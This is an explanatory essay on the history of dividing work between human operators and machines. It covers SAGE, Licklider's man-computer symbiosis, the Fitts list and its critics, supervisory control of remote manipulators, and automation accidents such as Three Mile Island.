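SAGE never faced a bomber attack, so its division of labor never had its most important test. The trials had narrower aims. IBM's account of the development describes the 1953 trials on Cape Cod as a search for obvious problems, with little attention to complete statistics. The 1954 trials measured capacity and accuracy, and an experimental sector finished in 1955 supplied data on reliability, programs and operating procedures. Everett and colleagues reported that the finished system took several seconds to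 respond to input when guiding weapons, and up to several minutes for some other functions. These speeds are strong evidence that the computer kept the picture current better than hand plotting did, but they don't show how well operators would have made the judgments left to them, such as identifying aircraft, in a real attack. Another reason for caution is that visitors to SAGE centers received the designers' paper as a handout. Earnest's 1989 message concerned two computer risks connected with SAGE that had stayed out of public view for thirty years.

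By Volmar's count, the Air Force began developing nearly two dozen computerized command and control systems in the late 1950s, most of them derived in some way from SAGE. These systems spread the combination of computer and console, but their number alone does not show whether tasks moved from operators to computers.

The Army's Patriot air and missile defense system, though not a replacement for SAGE, is the clearest later case of tasks moving from operators to the computer. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator has to order each engagement, much as a SAGE officer committed a weapon. In its automatic mode, the computer engages targets unless the operator stops it, so the operator's part is reduced from making the decision to catching a bad one. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) published an essay by a specialist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and had become less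 optimistic over that time that people could use such highly automated weapons safely and effectively.

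## Licklider's division of labor between people and computers

In SAGE the computer prepared a picture of the sector, and officers then judged what they saw. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that a person and a computer work on the same problem, passing parts of it back and forth within a single line of thought. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology. A fig tree, for example, cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, and the insect's larvae feed inside the tree.

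Licklider was a psychologist who studied hearing. In the early 1950s he joined the MIT study that led to Lincoln Laboratory, where engineers developed a computer-based air defense system. He helped start a group there, about half psychologists and half electrical engineers, to work on how to present information to operators. By 1960 he had moved to Bolt Beranek and Newman, an acoustics consulting firm that had bought a PDP-1, a small computer with a screen that one person could use directly. The Air Force paid for much of the work behind the paper.

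### The 1957 time study

Licklider could find no time-and-motion study of scientific work like those factory engineers had made of manual jobs. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to make one, with himself as the only subject. He soon noticed that his main activity was keeping records, and he gave up recording in the detail he had planned.

Licklider spent about 85 percent of what he had regarded as thinking time getting into a position to think, to decide or to learn something he needed. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he calculated for several hours to make the results comparable, and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what to attempt based on how much clerical work it would take.

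Licklider gave another example in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988). Jerry Elkind, a graduate student he supervised, had a stack of graphs from experiments on manual tracking, and neither of them could see a pattern. They drew heavy blobs over the data points, laid about a hundred sheets on the floor of an MIT building and looked down from a mezzanine. From there, the relationship was obvious.

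If the 85 percent figure is right, a machine that did all of Licklider's preparation instantly would have let him do the same thinking in 15 percent of the time, or nearly seven times as fast. A machine that halved the preparation time would have made him about 1.7 times as fast. Licklider did not make this calculation, and it leaves out both the time a person spends telling the machine what to do and the problems he had been avoiding but might then have taken on.

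The study is weak evidence of how anyone but Licklider worked. He was both the only subject and the observer, he had a stake in the answer, and he published neither the number of hours nor the rules for sorting them. He called the sampling inadequate and wrote that he hoped his pattern was not typical but feared it was. Later accounts have made the study sound firmer. Fano, a colleague from MIT, described it in his memoir *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider* as "a detailed and lengthy analysis" that found 85 percent of research time going to routine clerical or mechanical operations. But Licklider had left out the details, and his 85 percent covered all the preparation, which he described as mainly clerical without giving a figure for the clerical part.

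Licklider may also have learned something from the preparation. He told Aspray and Norberg that often, before the work was quite finished, "you knew how it was going to come out". Perhaps the last hours of plotting were a waste that a computer could have saved him. Or perhaps he knew the result because he had been handling the data, in which case some of the 85 percent he counted as preparation was thinking. We can't tell which from a log of hours.

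Even so, the study drew attention to what a person gives up by doing a task, which the Fitts list leaves out. Each hour Licklider spent plotting left him less time for the work the plot was meant to support. This is close to reasoning from comparative advantage, though he did not use the term and also thought that machines would do the clerical work better.

### The two lists

After a short passage headed "Comparative Capabilities of Men and Computers", Licklider divided the work of the future partnership between people and computers. The table shows his division beside the eleven statements of the 1951 Fitts list.

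| Who | Function in Licklider's partnership | Closest statement on the Fitts list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | set goals and supply the motivation | none |
| People | form hypotheses, ask questions, think of models and procedures | people reason inductively |
| People | remember that somebody did relevant work around 1947, and roughly where it appeared | people store a great deal and recall what is relevant |
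| People | define criteria and judge the computer's contributions | people exercise judgment |
| People | handle very rare situations and fill gaps where the computer has no routine | people improvise |
| Computers | turn hypotheses into models and test them against data | machines reason deductively and compute |
| Computers | calculate, transform data, plot graphs, run simulations | machines perform routine tasks and compute |
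| Computers | make elementary evaluations of proposed actions, using statistics or game theory | none (judgment is on the human side) |
| Computers | diagnose, match patterns and recognize relevance, in a secondary role | none (pattern perception is on the human side) |

Most of the human column in the Fitts list matches Licklider's account of what people do well. His paper's 27 references do not include the 1951 report, but the resemblance is not surprising. Licklider was a psychologist of the same generation as the report's ten authors, and Fano mentions that Licklider knew Fred Frick from Harvard, almost certainly the F. C. Frick who was one of the ten. Licklider's lists leave out detecting faint lights and sounds and applying great force, because he was dividing up the work of thinking rather than steering or keeping watch.

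The Fitts list and Licklider's comparison conflict over doing many things at once. Fitts and colleagues counted this as a strength of machines. Licklider thought that computers could perform only one or a few elementary operations at a time, while the human nervous system has very many channels active in parallel. Both can be right, because the 1951 group was considering how many separate tasks a person can attend to, and Licklider was considering how brains and the electronic computers of 1960 worked inside. But a designer who read only a one-line summary of each would get opposite advice.

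Choosing goals is not on the Fitts list, perhaps because no one had compared people and machines on this ability. Licklider gave the task to people "of course, at least in the early years", so he did not treat even this assignment as permanent.

He also let both partners work on the same function. The computer would do as much diagnosis and pattern matching as it usefully could, and the person would do the rest, with no fixed line between them. He expected that in many operations the two contributions would blend so thoroughly that nobody could separate them. For example, a person and a computer might both recall relevant precedents, and the computer might then suggest a course of action that the person's intuition already favored. A method that assigns each function to one party can't be used to describe who made that decision.

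### Close coupling

In 1960 people normally used computers for problems they had already formulated. A programmer had to foresee every alternative, and if an unforeseen one came up, the computation stopped until somebody extended the program. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate. The battle is long over by the time he gets twenty feet of paper covered in numbers, which only suggest a tactic that he should simulate.

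Licklider wanted people to work with the computer while they were still forming the question. His comparison of the six speech experiments shows how this might go. He would ask for the six curves on one scale, and the computer would convert and plot them. He might notice that one curve lies apart from the others, wonder whether that experimenter measured noise differently, and ask for the plot again under another definition. Each request would depend on what he saw in the last plot, so nobody could write out the whole sequence beforehand. The computer would do nearly all of the work, but he would decide each step. He conceded that a person who can think a problem through in advance does not need to work with a computer this way.

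One of several obstacles was money, since a large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. Licklider's remedy was time-sharing, in which one machine switches rapidly among many users, who divide the cost. His group at Bolt Beranek and Newman tried it on a small scale, probably in 1960, by dividing the PDP-1's screen into quarters for four users. He later told Aspray and Norberg that this was more of an exercise, because the machine didn't have much computing power to share.

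People also had few ways to communicate with a computer. Most available machines offered nothing better than an electric typewriter, and Licklider knew of nothing as convenient as a pencil and pad. He wanted a surface on which both the person and the computer could draw and write.

The hardest obstacle may have been language. Licklider observed that people give each other goals but have to give computers courses, meaning every step in order. Few people leave Boston for Los Angeles with a detailed specification of the route. He thought computers could come closer to working from goals if people could call up ready-made routines by name and string them together, or if programs could devise their own procedures for reaching a stated goal. He expected computers to manage the second "in due course", although researchers had so far demonstrated only the principle. His forecast therefore implied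 that at least one of the jobs he gave to people, thinking of procedures, would eventually move to computers.

### Humanly extended machines

Licklider distinguished his proposal from two other arrangements. The first was "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from a 1954 paper by J. D. North. The operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the machine only extended his arm or his eye. The second was the semi-automatic system, which engineers had tried to automate fully but had fallen short. The people who remained mainly performed functions that had proved infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". Licklider suggested that North might call these systems "humanly extended machines".

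Licklider did not name SAGE in this passage on "semi-automatic" systems, although the acronym stood for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. A few pages later he mentioned it with approval because its computers suggested courses of action. His complaint was therefore about designers giving operators whatever tasks were left over after automation, the practice that Bainbridge attacked in 1983.

Licklider also criticized, more mildly, how such systems seated people. He wrote that laboratory experiments had repeatedly found important advantages in letting operators coordinate informally around one large display. The more common arrangement, used in SAGE, put operators at individual consoles and relied on a computer to coordinate them. He cited none of these experiments, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

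Licklider's own list also gives people tasks left over from the computer's work. They were to fill in where the computer had no routine for the circumstances, and to handle very unlikely situations. He justified the second task by pointing out that many small probabilities can add up to a large one. Suppose a system can go wrong in a thousand unforeseen ways, each with a one in ten thousand chance of happening on a given day. If they are independent, at least one will happen on about one day in ten. Engineers would not find it worthwhile to program a response to each, but somebody has to respond when one occurs.

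A SAGE officer and a symbiotic partner might therefore face the same rare emergency, but the partner should already understand the problem when the computer runs out of routines, because he has been asking the questions and judging the answers all along. The 1951 group had wanted operators to have active work for this reason. Licklider did not make this argument, and he wrote nothing about boredom or loss of practice. He saw handing over plotting and calculating to a computer as pure gain.

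### An interim of "10 or 500" years

Licklider's paper is probably the best-known argument for giving people and computers complementary roles, but he did not claim that those roles would last. He wrote that man-computer symbiosis "is probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems", and he thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered exclusively human. He cited Herbert Gelernter's program, which already proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes.

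He still expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. To estimate its length, he started from an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Counted from 1960, the interim could end anywhere from 1975 to 2465, a range too wide to be a useful forecast.

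He had good reason for caution, because expert estimates were changing quickly. Two or three years earlier, specialists had expected automatic recognition of a sizable spoken vocabulary to take ten or fifteen years, but by 1960 some of them expected it to take five. In the early 1960s, his group studying the future of libraries also estimated that the computing a given sum could buy doubled every two years. At that rate, the same money would buy about 180 times as much after a fifteen-year interim, and much of the reason for a division of labor based on scarce machine time would be gone.

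It is less clear how firmly Licklider believed that the interim would end. He conceded this partly to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", where "other" implies that he was one himself. The paper's opening summary doesn't mention the interim.

Licklider thought the partnership would be worthwhile even if it were temporary, as long as it lasted long enough to justify five years of development. He predicted that the years of its use would be "intellectually the most creative and exciting in the history of mankind". But he compared the partnership only with a person working alone, and he had no experiment to show that it would do better. When machines alone became capable of the same thinking, designers would need to compare the partnership with the machine by itself. Licklider did not discuss how they would do this, or what people would do if the machine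 performed better.

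## Objections to comparing people with machines

Licklider expected computers to take over some of the jobs he gave to people, but he still divided the work by asking what each did well. In the early 1960s, human factors researchers began to argue that this was the wrong question. Two of them, Fitts and Chapanis, had helped write the 1951 list.

Designers can use the Fitts list as a rule for giving each function to whichever performs it better, a person or a machine, and historians can use it as a description that predicts which functions engineers have automated. Some objections seriously weaken the rule but hardly affect the description.

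### The paradox of comparability

About ten years after the Fitts report, two experienced observers, Swain and Wohl, concluded that nobody had an adequate method for allocating functions. Jordan took up their complaint in 1963 and blamed the practice of comparing people with machines, an argument that later critics also made.

1. To compare a person with a machine at some function, a designer has to describe the function in terms that apply to both.
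2. Once somebody has described a function exactly, engineers can generally build a machine that performs it more efficiently than a person.
3. So wherever a designer can make the comparison exactly, the machine wins.
4. A designer who keeps following the comparison will keep removing people from the system.

Jordan concluded that to the extent a person becomes comparable to a machine, "we do not really need him any more". As de Winter and Dodou point out, he thought the facts in every version of the Fitts list were correct, but objected to how designers used them.

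Fitts had reached the same conclusion a year earlier, in 1962. He wrote that anyone who understood how a person performs a function would have a mathematical model of it, and could presumably use the model to build a device that performed it as well or better. If engineers could not build the device, that showed only that psychologists did not yet understand the function. On this view, the human column of the 1951 list contains the functions that psychologists had not yet explained. Fitts called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" and said he had fallen into the trap of trying to make a list.

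The Cornfield air defense program is a small example of the paradox. Once Murray had expressed tactical judgment in numbers, the Illiac computer could choose the weapons, a job the Fitts list would have left to an officer.

The last step of the argument is weaker than the others because a person who is worse than the machine at every function may still have a comparative advantage in some of them, as long as machine time is scarce.

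De Winter and Dodou instead call the paradox fallacious, because the list gives people exactly the abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning and judgment. If step 2 applies only to functions that somebody has described, it does not apply to the abilities in the human column.

That reply worked in 1951, but it assumes that nobody can build a machine to do something nobody can describe. Machine learning makes this possible. To make a program that recognizes faces, engineers collect pictures labeled with the right names, and a training procedure adjusts the program's numerical settings until its answers match the labels. They need many correct answers and a way to count mistakes, but no theory of how a person recognizes a face. De Winter and Dodou themselves list face recognition, lip-reading and chess among the activities in which computers could already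 beat people under certain conditions by 2011.

Jordan's conclusion still holds, although one of his premises no longer does. A designer can now compare a person with a machine without describing the function exactly, by scoring both on the same cases. This doesn't work for functions where people can't supply the right answers or agree on a score, as Murray found when he tried to score Cornfield's tactics. In such cases the comparison cannot favor either the person or the machine, and the operator keeps the work only until somebody finds an acceptable way to score it.

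Many specialists still assign judgment to people. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff that has not been peer reviewed, examined 123 works on function allocation published after 1983. Few cited the Fitts list, but nearly all the works that discussed keeping people involved recommended that people make the decisions. The reviewers attribute this agreement to machines' present inability to develop judgment and expertise. They also write that some machines now match or exceed people at tasks once considered uniquely human. The works they plotted by year run only to the early 2020s, so the agreement is better evidence of what researchers recommended than of what machines can do now.

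Jordan's paradox is mainly an objection to using the Fitts list as a rule for assigning work. A designer who applies the rule each time machines improve will leave the operator with whatever nobody has yet specified or trained a machine to do, which is known as leftover allocation. The paradox is a weaker objection to the list as a description, because the list's claims cover only "present-day" machines, so functions can move from one column to the other as machines improve.

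### An incomplete comparison

Other critics accepted the comparison but thought that even if all eleven statements were true, a designer could not divide the work from them alone. The comparison leaves out cost, motivation, changing conditions and how well either a person or a machine can perform the function in absolute terms. De Winter and Dodou name Chapanis (1965) and Price (1985) among the many who made such objections.

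Price had already helped to work out the point about tasks that people and machines both do well, or both do badly. *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) plots each function as a point in a square. Its distance from the left edge shows how well people perform the function, and its height shows how well a machine does. The two perform equally well along the diagonal. The Fitts list shows only which side of the diagonal a function lies on, but its position along the diagonal matters too. Both people and machines can sort objects by size very well at low speed, but neither is well suited to weighing many different values against each other. In the early days of flying, piloting an aircraft belonged in the corner where both do badly.

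Pulliam and colleagues turned the square into a set of decisions.

| People's performance | Machine's performance | What the designer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| acceptable | unacceptable | gives the function to people |
| unacceptable | acceptable | gives it to the machine |
| unacceptable | unacceptable | redesigns the function, or keeps it only as a last resort |
| acceptable, and much better than the machine's | acceptable | prefers people |
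| acceptable | acceptable, and much better than people's | prefers the machine |
| acceptable | acceptable, and about as good as people's | decides by cost, workers' preferences or experience with earlier designs |

Even where people or machines perform much better, cost, the law or workers' preferences can lead designers to depart from the table. Pulliam and colleagues put no numbers on the square because each of its sides combines many variables that are hard to measure. Without numbers, designers still have to judge where "about as good" begins.

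A fixed list cannot account for changing conditions, because which party is better at a task changes from hour to hour. Hancock and Scallen argued in 1996 that designers never know enough about a situation to describe every task in the way the list requires. Rouse asked in 1994 why a task should belong strictly to one performer when either could often do it acceptably. Dickerson and colleagues describe a method that applies this idea to a person and a robot assembling a device together. The method first divides the tasks using estimates of how demanding each one is, then tracks the person's speed and errors. It moves tasks to the robot when the person slows down or makes too many mistakes, and moves them back when the person recovers.

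In reply, de Winter and Dodou concede nearly all the omissions but deny that they matter for a scientific theory, since every theory leaves things out. They think that adding variables usually makes a theory less general. Their example is a 2008 system that calculated how long to delay messages to a car driver from the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road. It yields a precise figure for workload, but they doubt that the figure would hold on a real road, where many other things affect the driver. They also note that researchers had tested many of the newer models only in laboratories. This is a fair warning about dynamic allocation, which all the papers in Dickerson's review that dealt with keeping people involved favored over a static division.

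The reply supports the list as a theory but doesn't help designers, because a designer who ignores cost will build the wrong system. Cost also weakens the list as a description of how work is divided. SAGE's designers, who weighed cost along with need and feasibility, left some operators reading steering figures to pilots, though a data link also did that job. Anyone using the list's eleven statements to predict how that function was assigned would have been wrong.

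### The substitution myth

In 1997, Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings gave the name "substitution myth" to the idea that a machine can take a person's place in one function and leave everything else as it was. Sidney Dekker and Woods used the idea in 2002 to reject the Fitts list altogether. They argued that a designer who compares abilities function by function has to assume that the rest of the operator's work stays the same after a machine takes one function over. In practice, the operator gets new work, such as setting up the machine, checking it and understanding what it is doing. This work changes what the operator knows and practices, and so what he is good at. Dekker later wrote that using a computer's strength "creates new human strengths and weaknesses". A comparison made before the change therefore may not hold after it.

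For example, a reactor's pressurizer is a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure, and its water level helps control room operators judge how much coolant the system holds. Keeping that level steady is routine and repetitive, so the Fitts list assigns the job to a machine.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a small leak drains 50 liters a minute and the reserve tank holds 6,000 liters. An operator controlling the level by hand would have to add 500 liters every ten minutes, and would soon wonder where the water was going. An automatic controller replaces the water as it leaks, so the gauge reads normal for two hours, until the reserve runs out. The level then falls and an alarm sounds. Pulliam and colleagues describe this kind of failure and expect the operator to respond first by increasing the flow from the reserve, without realizing that it is empty.

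When the operator added the water himself, noticing a leak was part of the same job. After automation, the controller makes up for the lost water, so the level no longer gives early warning and somebody has to watch how hard the controller is working. The designers removed the task of adding water but created another that no list of the old tasks would have included. Air traffic controllers had similarly gained a new task around 1950, when radar required them to match dots to flights.

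A display of the flow from the reserve might be enough, if the operator looked at it, so the example does not show that engineers should have left the level to him. Pulliam and colleagues wanted control rooms to give operators the right data about automated functions and also to require them to do something with it, so that they would keep an accurate mental model of the plant.

The substitution argument weakens the comparison more for some abilities than for others. Automating control of the water level will not make an operator's eyes less sensitive or his reactions much slower, but it can easily make him less familiar with the state of the plant. Later experiments on monitoring and loss of skill tested such effects. The claim that human strengths are not fixed is therefore much stronger for knowledge and practice than for the senses.

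De Winter and Dodou reply that the list never treated people as replaceable parts, because flexible human abilities are central to it. They add that the 1951 report warned about monitoring and lost skill decades before the critics did. But those warnings are in the pages around the list's eleven statements. The list itself includes improvisation as a human strength without mentioning that a person may improvise badly after months of watching a controller do the work. The warnings therefore defend Fitts and his colleagues, but not the list. The objection is serious for a designer but matters much less to someone predicting which functions engineers will automate, because engineers often automate a function before anyone has worked out what new tasks will follow.

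### The defense by six criteria

De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list mainly by arguing that its critics have misjudged its purpose. The two researchers treat it as a scientific theory meant to explain allocations that engineers have already made, not to guide engineering decisions, and they judge it by six criteria that cognitive scientists had drawn up for comparing models.

| Criterion | Their case for the list |
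| --- | --- |
| Plausibility: are the assumptions believable? | Performance is the main force behind automation, so engineers automate what machines do better |
| Explanatory adequacy: does it fit what is known? | The statements don't contradict each other, and they rest on the psychology of the time |
| Interpretability: can people understand it? | It has no equations and no linked functions |
| Simplicity: is it as simple as possible? | No other model of allocation matches it |
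| Descriptive adequacy: does it fit the data? | In real systems, machines mostly collect data and run automatic controls, while operators diagnose, plan and decide |
| Generalizability: does it hold for new cases? | It covers physical and mental work, and its general pattern still held after sixty years |

Interpretability and simplicity explain well why people kept citing the list, but a false theory can have both, so the case for the list rests mostly on the last two criteria. To show that it fits the data, de Winter and Dodou cite other researchers' general observations about aviation, robotics and driving rather than counting functions across a sample of systems. In a proper test, judges would rate people and machines at each function without knowing which functions engineers later automated, and researchers would then compare the ratings with what happened. If judges instead took the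 automation of a function as evidence that machines were better at it, the theory could never fail. De Winter and Dodou complain that rival theories are hard to falsify, but the same could be true of theirs.

They also include cost, along with precision, power and speed, in the performance that drives automation. Cost does not appear in any of the eleven statements of the 1951 list. Including it lets their theory explain why the SAGE operators read figures over the radio, but also makes the theory broader than the list.

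On generalizability, they concede that some of the statements may no longer be valid. In 2011 they could still argue that people in highly automated systems kept sight of the larger picture by perceiving patterns, reasoning inductively and improvising. The principle that engineers automate what machines do better has held up best, though researchers would have to fill in the two columns again as machines improve. The principle is plausible as a rough description, but it does not tell a designer whether the usual allocation is a good one.

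### Lintern's complaint

Dekker and Woods recommended that developers stop asking who does what and work out how to make automated systems good "team players" that coordinate with people. Lintern, another human factors researcher, replied that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon function allocation. De Winter and Dodou agree, and add that theories of partnership do not settle whether to automate a particular function.

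Each side is partly right about the pressurizer. A designer who thinks about teamwork would have the controller report that it was drawing far more water than usual, which is good advice that a designer would never get from the Fitts list. But somebody still has to decide whether a controller or an operator adds the water, and advice on coordination does not settle that. The complaint is therefore fair against Dekker and Woods, but less fair against critics who kept the question and changed how to answer it. *Function allocation in complex systems*, a 2013 article from researchers at Sheffield and Leeds, calls for an explicit allocation stage early in design that involves several groups of stakeholders, uses evidence, considers risks and is revised repeatedly.

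Pulliam and colleagues had worked out such a procedure in detail thirty years earlier. Designers first identify the functions they must automate, for instance because the law requires it or people would react too slowly. Next they identify those that people must perform, such as developing strategies or deciding what matters. They do this for the whole plant, then for its subsystems and their parts, and assign each remaining function to a person or a machine, whichever is the better choice. They treat the result as a hypothesis and check whether people can physically and mentally do everything assigned to them, and whether the whole job is coherent and acceptable to an operator. If either check fails, they change the allocation. The check on the whole job catches problems that designers would miss if they applied the Fitts list one function at a time.

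Pulliam and colleagues proposed a procedure for allocating functions between people and machines, but it is not clear that anyone would use it. In 1979 and 1980, the company where most of them worked had studied how the US Department of Defense bought its systems. The department required designers to allocate functions, and several models for doing so existed, but the company found no published case in which designers had done it in an orderly way for a whole system. Pulliam and colleagues called the problem intractable and did not claim that their procedure would solve it. In 1997, a review that collected practitioners' opinions found that the Fitts list or some variant of it was still the most widely used technique.

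## Supervisory control: the operator as planner, monitor and fallback

The procedures that Pulliam, Price and their colleagues proposed in 1983 for assigning functions were meant for plants still being designed. Twenty years earlier, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had taken up a task that a person and a computer would have to divide while doing it. They wanted an operator on Earth to control a mechanical hand on the Moon. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to get there and back, and this delay changed what the operator could usefully do.

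### Steering through a delay

Suppose the hand moves at five centimeters a second and its operator sees the result of each command three seconds late. He releases the control when the hand appears to reach a block, but the hand stops fifteen centimeters past it. If he steers back the same way, he overshoots on the other side.

Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, studied simple and complex tasks with a delay between the operator's control and the manipulator. Most operators worked out a remedy without being taught one. They made a move, stopped, waited to see where the hand had ended up, and then made the next move. Ferrell could predict how long a task would take with a delay from data collected without one, because the extra time goes into the waits. In simplified form:

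time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

A hypothetical task takes 20 seconds by hand without a delay and requires eight waits with one. If the operator's reaction time is 0.2 seconds, a three-second delay adds 8 × 3.2 = 25.6 seconds, which more than doubles the time the task takes.

If a small computer with touch sensors is placed beside the hand, the operator can send one instruction, such as "grasp that block", and the computer makes all the small corrections on the spot, with immediate feedback. The operator waits only to learn whether it worked. If the computer is as quick as a person working without a delay, the times compare as follows.

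| Delay | Operator makes every move | Operator sends one instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 46 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 12 seconds | 118 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 20 minutes, as on some days to Mars | 2 hours 40 minutes | about 20 minutes |

Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed this arrangement for work on the Moon and beyond, with a computer-controlled unit on site that could make limited decisions of its own under supervision from Earth. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, spent much of his career on what became known as supervisory control.

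Operators do not always need such help. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a much later test for remote surgery, people began to move and pause when the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds. When the experimenters set a pace that left no time for pausing, accuracy got much worse at these longer delays. Engineers can also reduce the waiting without handing any of the work to the machine. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* describes a display that draws a simulated arm over the delayed television picture. The drawn arm responds immediately, so the operator can make several moves before stopping to check.

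### An early test

McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tested the idea in the same MIT laboratory. He programmed a PDP-1 computer to show a pair of fingers, a rectangular block and a hole in the ground. The subjects, engineering graduate students including McCandlish himself, had to pick up the block and fit it into the hole. He could delay their commands by up to 17 seconds. They first tried to steer continuously, then switched to moving and waiting. Two of them did not notice a 0.27-second delay and refused to believe there was one.

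In his last experiment, two subjects could use three automatic routines, one to grasp and lift the block, one to lower it and search for the hole, and one to set it down and let go. While a routine was running, the program ignored the subject's steering, but he could switch the routine off. The table gives each man's average time in seconds.

| Subject | No delay, by hand | No delay, with all routines | 12.8 s delay, by hand | 12.8 s delay, with all routines |
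| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D.B. | 90 | 140 | 260, later 210 | 207 |
| K.C. | 91 | 129 | 230 | 286 |

The routines did not clearly save time even at the longest delay, where simple arithmetic predicts a large gain. They were slow, partly because they stopped the heavy block before each step, and without a delay this irritated both men. K.C. also seems to have waited as much with the routines as he did by hand. The delay added about 140 seconds to his runs by hand and about 158 to his runs with the routines, equal to eleven or twelve delays in each case. McCandlish had expected the routines to remove the pauses in which an operator checks that one move has worked before making the next, but the operators still paused.

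The number of commands did fall, by about a third for both subjects at the long delay. With the routines, they found the task much easier and looked less strained. D.B. objected when he had to go back to working without them, although he then did slightly better than in his first attempt by hand. Two subjects are too few to draw conclusions about speed, and *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, a preliminary evaluation of another system, reported shorter completion times and a preference for supervisory control. The saving evidently depends on how good the routines are and on whether the operator trusts them enough to stop checking every step.

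### Two loops and five jobs

Supervisory control has two feedback loops. In the inner loop, a computer senses the process and adjusts it many times a second. In the outer loop, a person gives that computer goals, limits and instructions for things that might go wrong, and the computer reports progress and difficulties. When the process is far away, there are often two computers, one beside the person that helps with planning and displays the results, and one at the site that controls the process.

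Supervisory control can be used even when the operator is close to the machine. Sheridan took the term from the way a human supervisor directs a subordinate, who may be in the next room. It can also help when there is no communication delay, because a local computer can react to a slipping object faster than a person can.

He later divided the supervisor's work into five jobs. A system that the MIT laboratory built in the late 1970s illustrates them. Its operator could teach a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut and put it in a box.

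The operator starts by *planning* which parts of the job to do by hand and which to leave to the computer. Sheridan thought nobody could settle this choice in general, and the operator would have to make it again in each new situation. He suggested giving operators a simulator to try out commands before using up anything valuable.

The operator then *taught* the computer. He placed the arm on the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and set how hard to grip. He had the hand turn half a circle and pull outward. If the hand met more than a certain resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, and the program repeated the turn and pull. Otherwise the arm carried the nut away. The operator could mark positions as relative, so that the same program worked on any nut wherever he placed the hand, while the position of the box stayed fixed. Teaching takes effort, and McCandlish quoted a warning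 that a richer command language, closer to ordinary speech, can make it harder for users to fit their meaning to the formal system.

While the program ran, the operator *monitored* it, and he could *intervene* by pulling on a control handle. Taking over was awkward because the arm had moved and its position no longer matched the handle's, so he had to realign the two before he could steer. Finally, he *learned* from the run so that he could plan and teach better the next time.

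The five jobs need very different amounts of attention. A good program for the nut could leave the operator with only monitoring to do for long stretches, the kind of work the 1951 group had advised against. He would also have to intervene exactly when his plan had failed.

### Cockpits and control rooms

Engineers outside the laboratory had been moving people into this role since computers began to run industrial processes in the late 1950s. An operator who had opened and closed a valve to keep a tank at the right level now typed in the level and watched the system maintain it. Airline pilots increasingly programmed a route and let the autopilot fly it.

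In *Flight-Deck Automation: Promises and Problems*, Wiener and Curry (1980) argued that the question was no longer whether engineers could automate a cockpit function but whether they should. They doubted that automation always made the whole system safer, and suspected that cockpits might already be too automated. Their most useful distinction was between automating control and automating monitoring. An autopilot flies the aircraft while the pilot monitors it, whereas a ground proximity warning system monitors the aircraft's height while the pilot flies. Designers can choose how much of each to install, so a cockpit with very little automatic control can still have a great deal of automatic monitoring.

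An Eastern Air Lines crash in Florida in December 1972 shows why the difference matters. The crew left the autopilot to hold their altitude while they tried to find out whether a landing gear light had failed. The autopilot stopped holding altitude, and nobody noticed the slow descent. An altitude warning sounded, but the crew did not respond. About a hundred people died. The pilots had become monitors of the autopilot but had not assigned that job to any one of them. The 1951 group had wanted machines to monitor people instead, an idea that Roscoe in 1997 called a cornerstone of modern system design.

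During the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the monitoring equipment hindered the operators. A relief valve at the top of the reactor's pressurizer opened as it should and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, which meant only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it had closed. President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and the alarm printer fell more than two hours behind events.

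At Three Mile Island, emergency pumps started automatically and sent water into the reactor, as designed. The reactor was losing coolant, but the water level in the pressurizer was rising, so the operators thought there was too much water and cut the flow back. Much of the core melted. The automatic response had been right, and the operators reversed it because their instruments were misleading and their training had not prepared them for this case. The 100 alarms also made it harder for them to work out what had happened. A design that relies on a person to intervene therefore has to help that person understand the situation as well as let them take control.

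### Ten levels

Direct control and supervisory control are the two ends of one spectrum (Niemeyer, 2016, *Telerobotics*), and designers needed names for the points in between. The best-known attempt came from work on undersea vehicles. An untethered vehicle has to communicate by sound, which travels about 1,500 meters a second in water, so at a depth of 1,500 meters its operator has a round-trip delay of two seconds, nearly as long as the delay to the Moon. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed ways to control such vehicles with different degrees of automation and included a scale of ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) reworded the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and the table paraphrases their version.

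| Level | What the computer does | 
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help. The person makes every decision and takes every action. |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible decisions or actions. |
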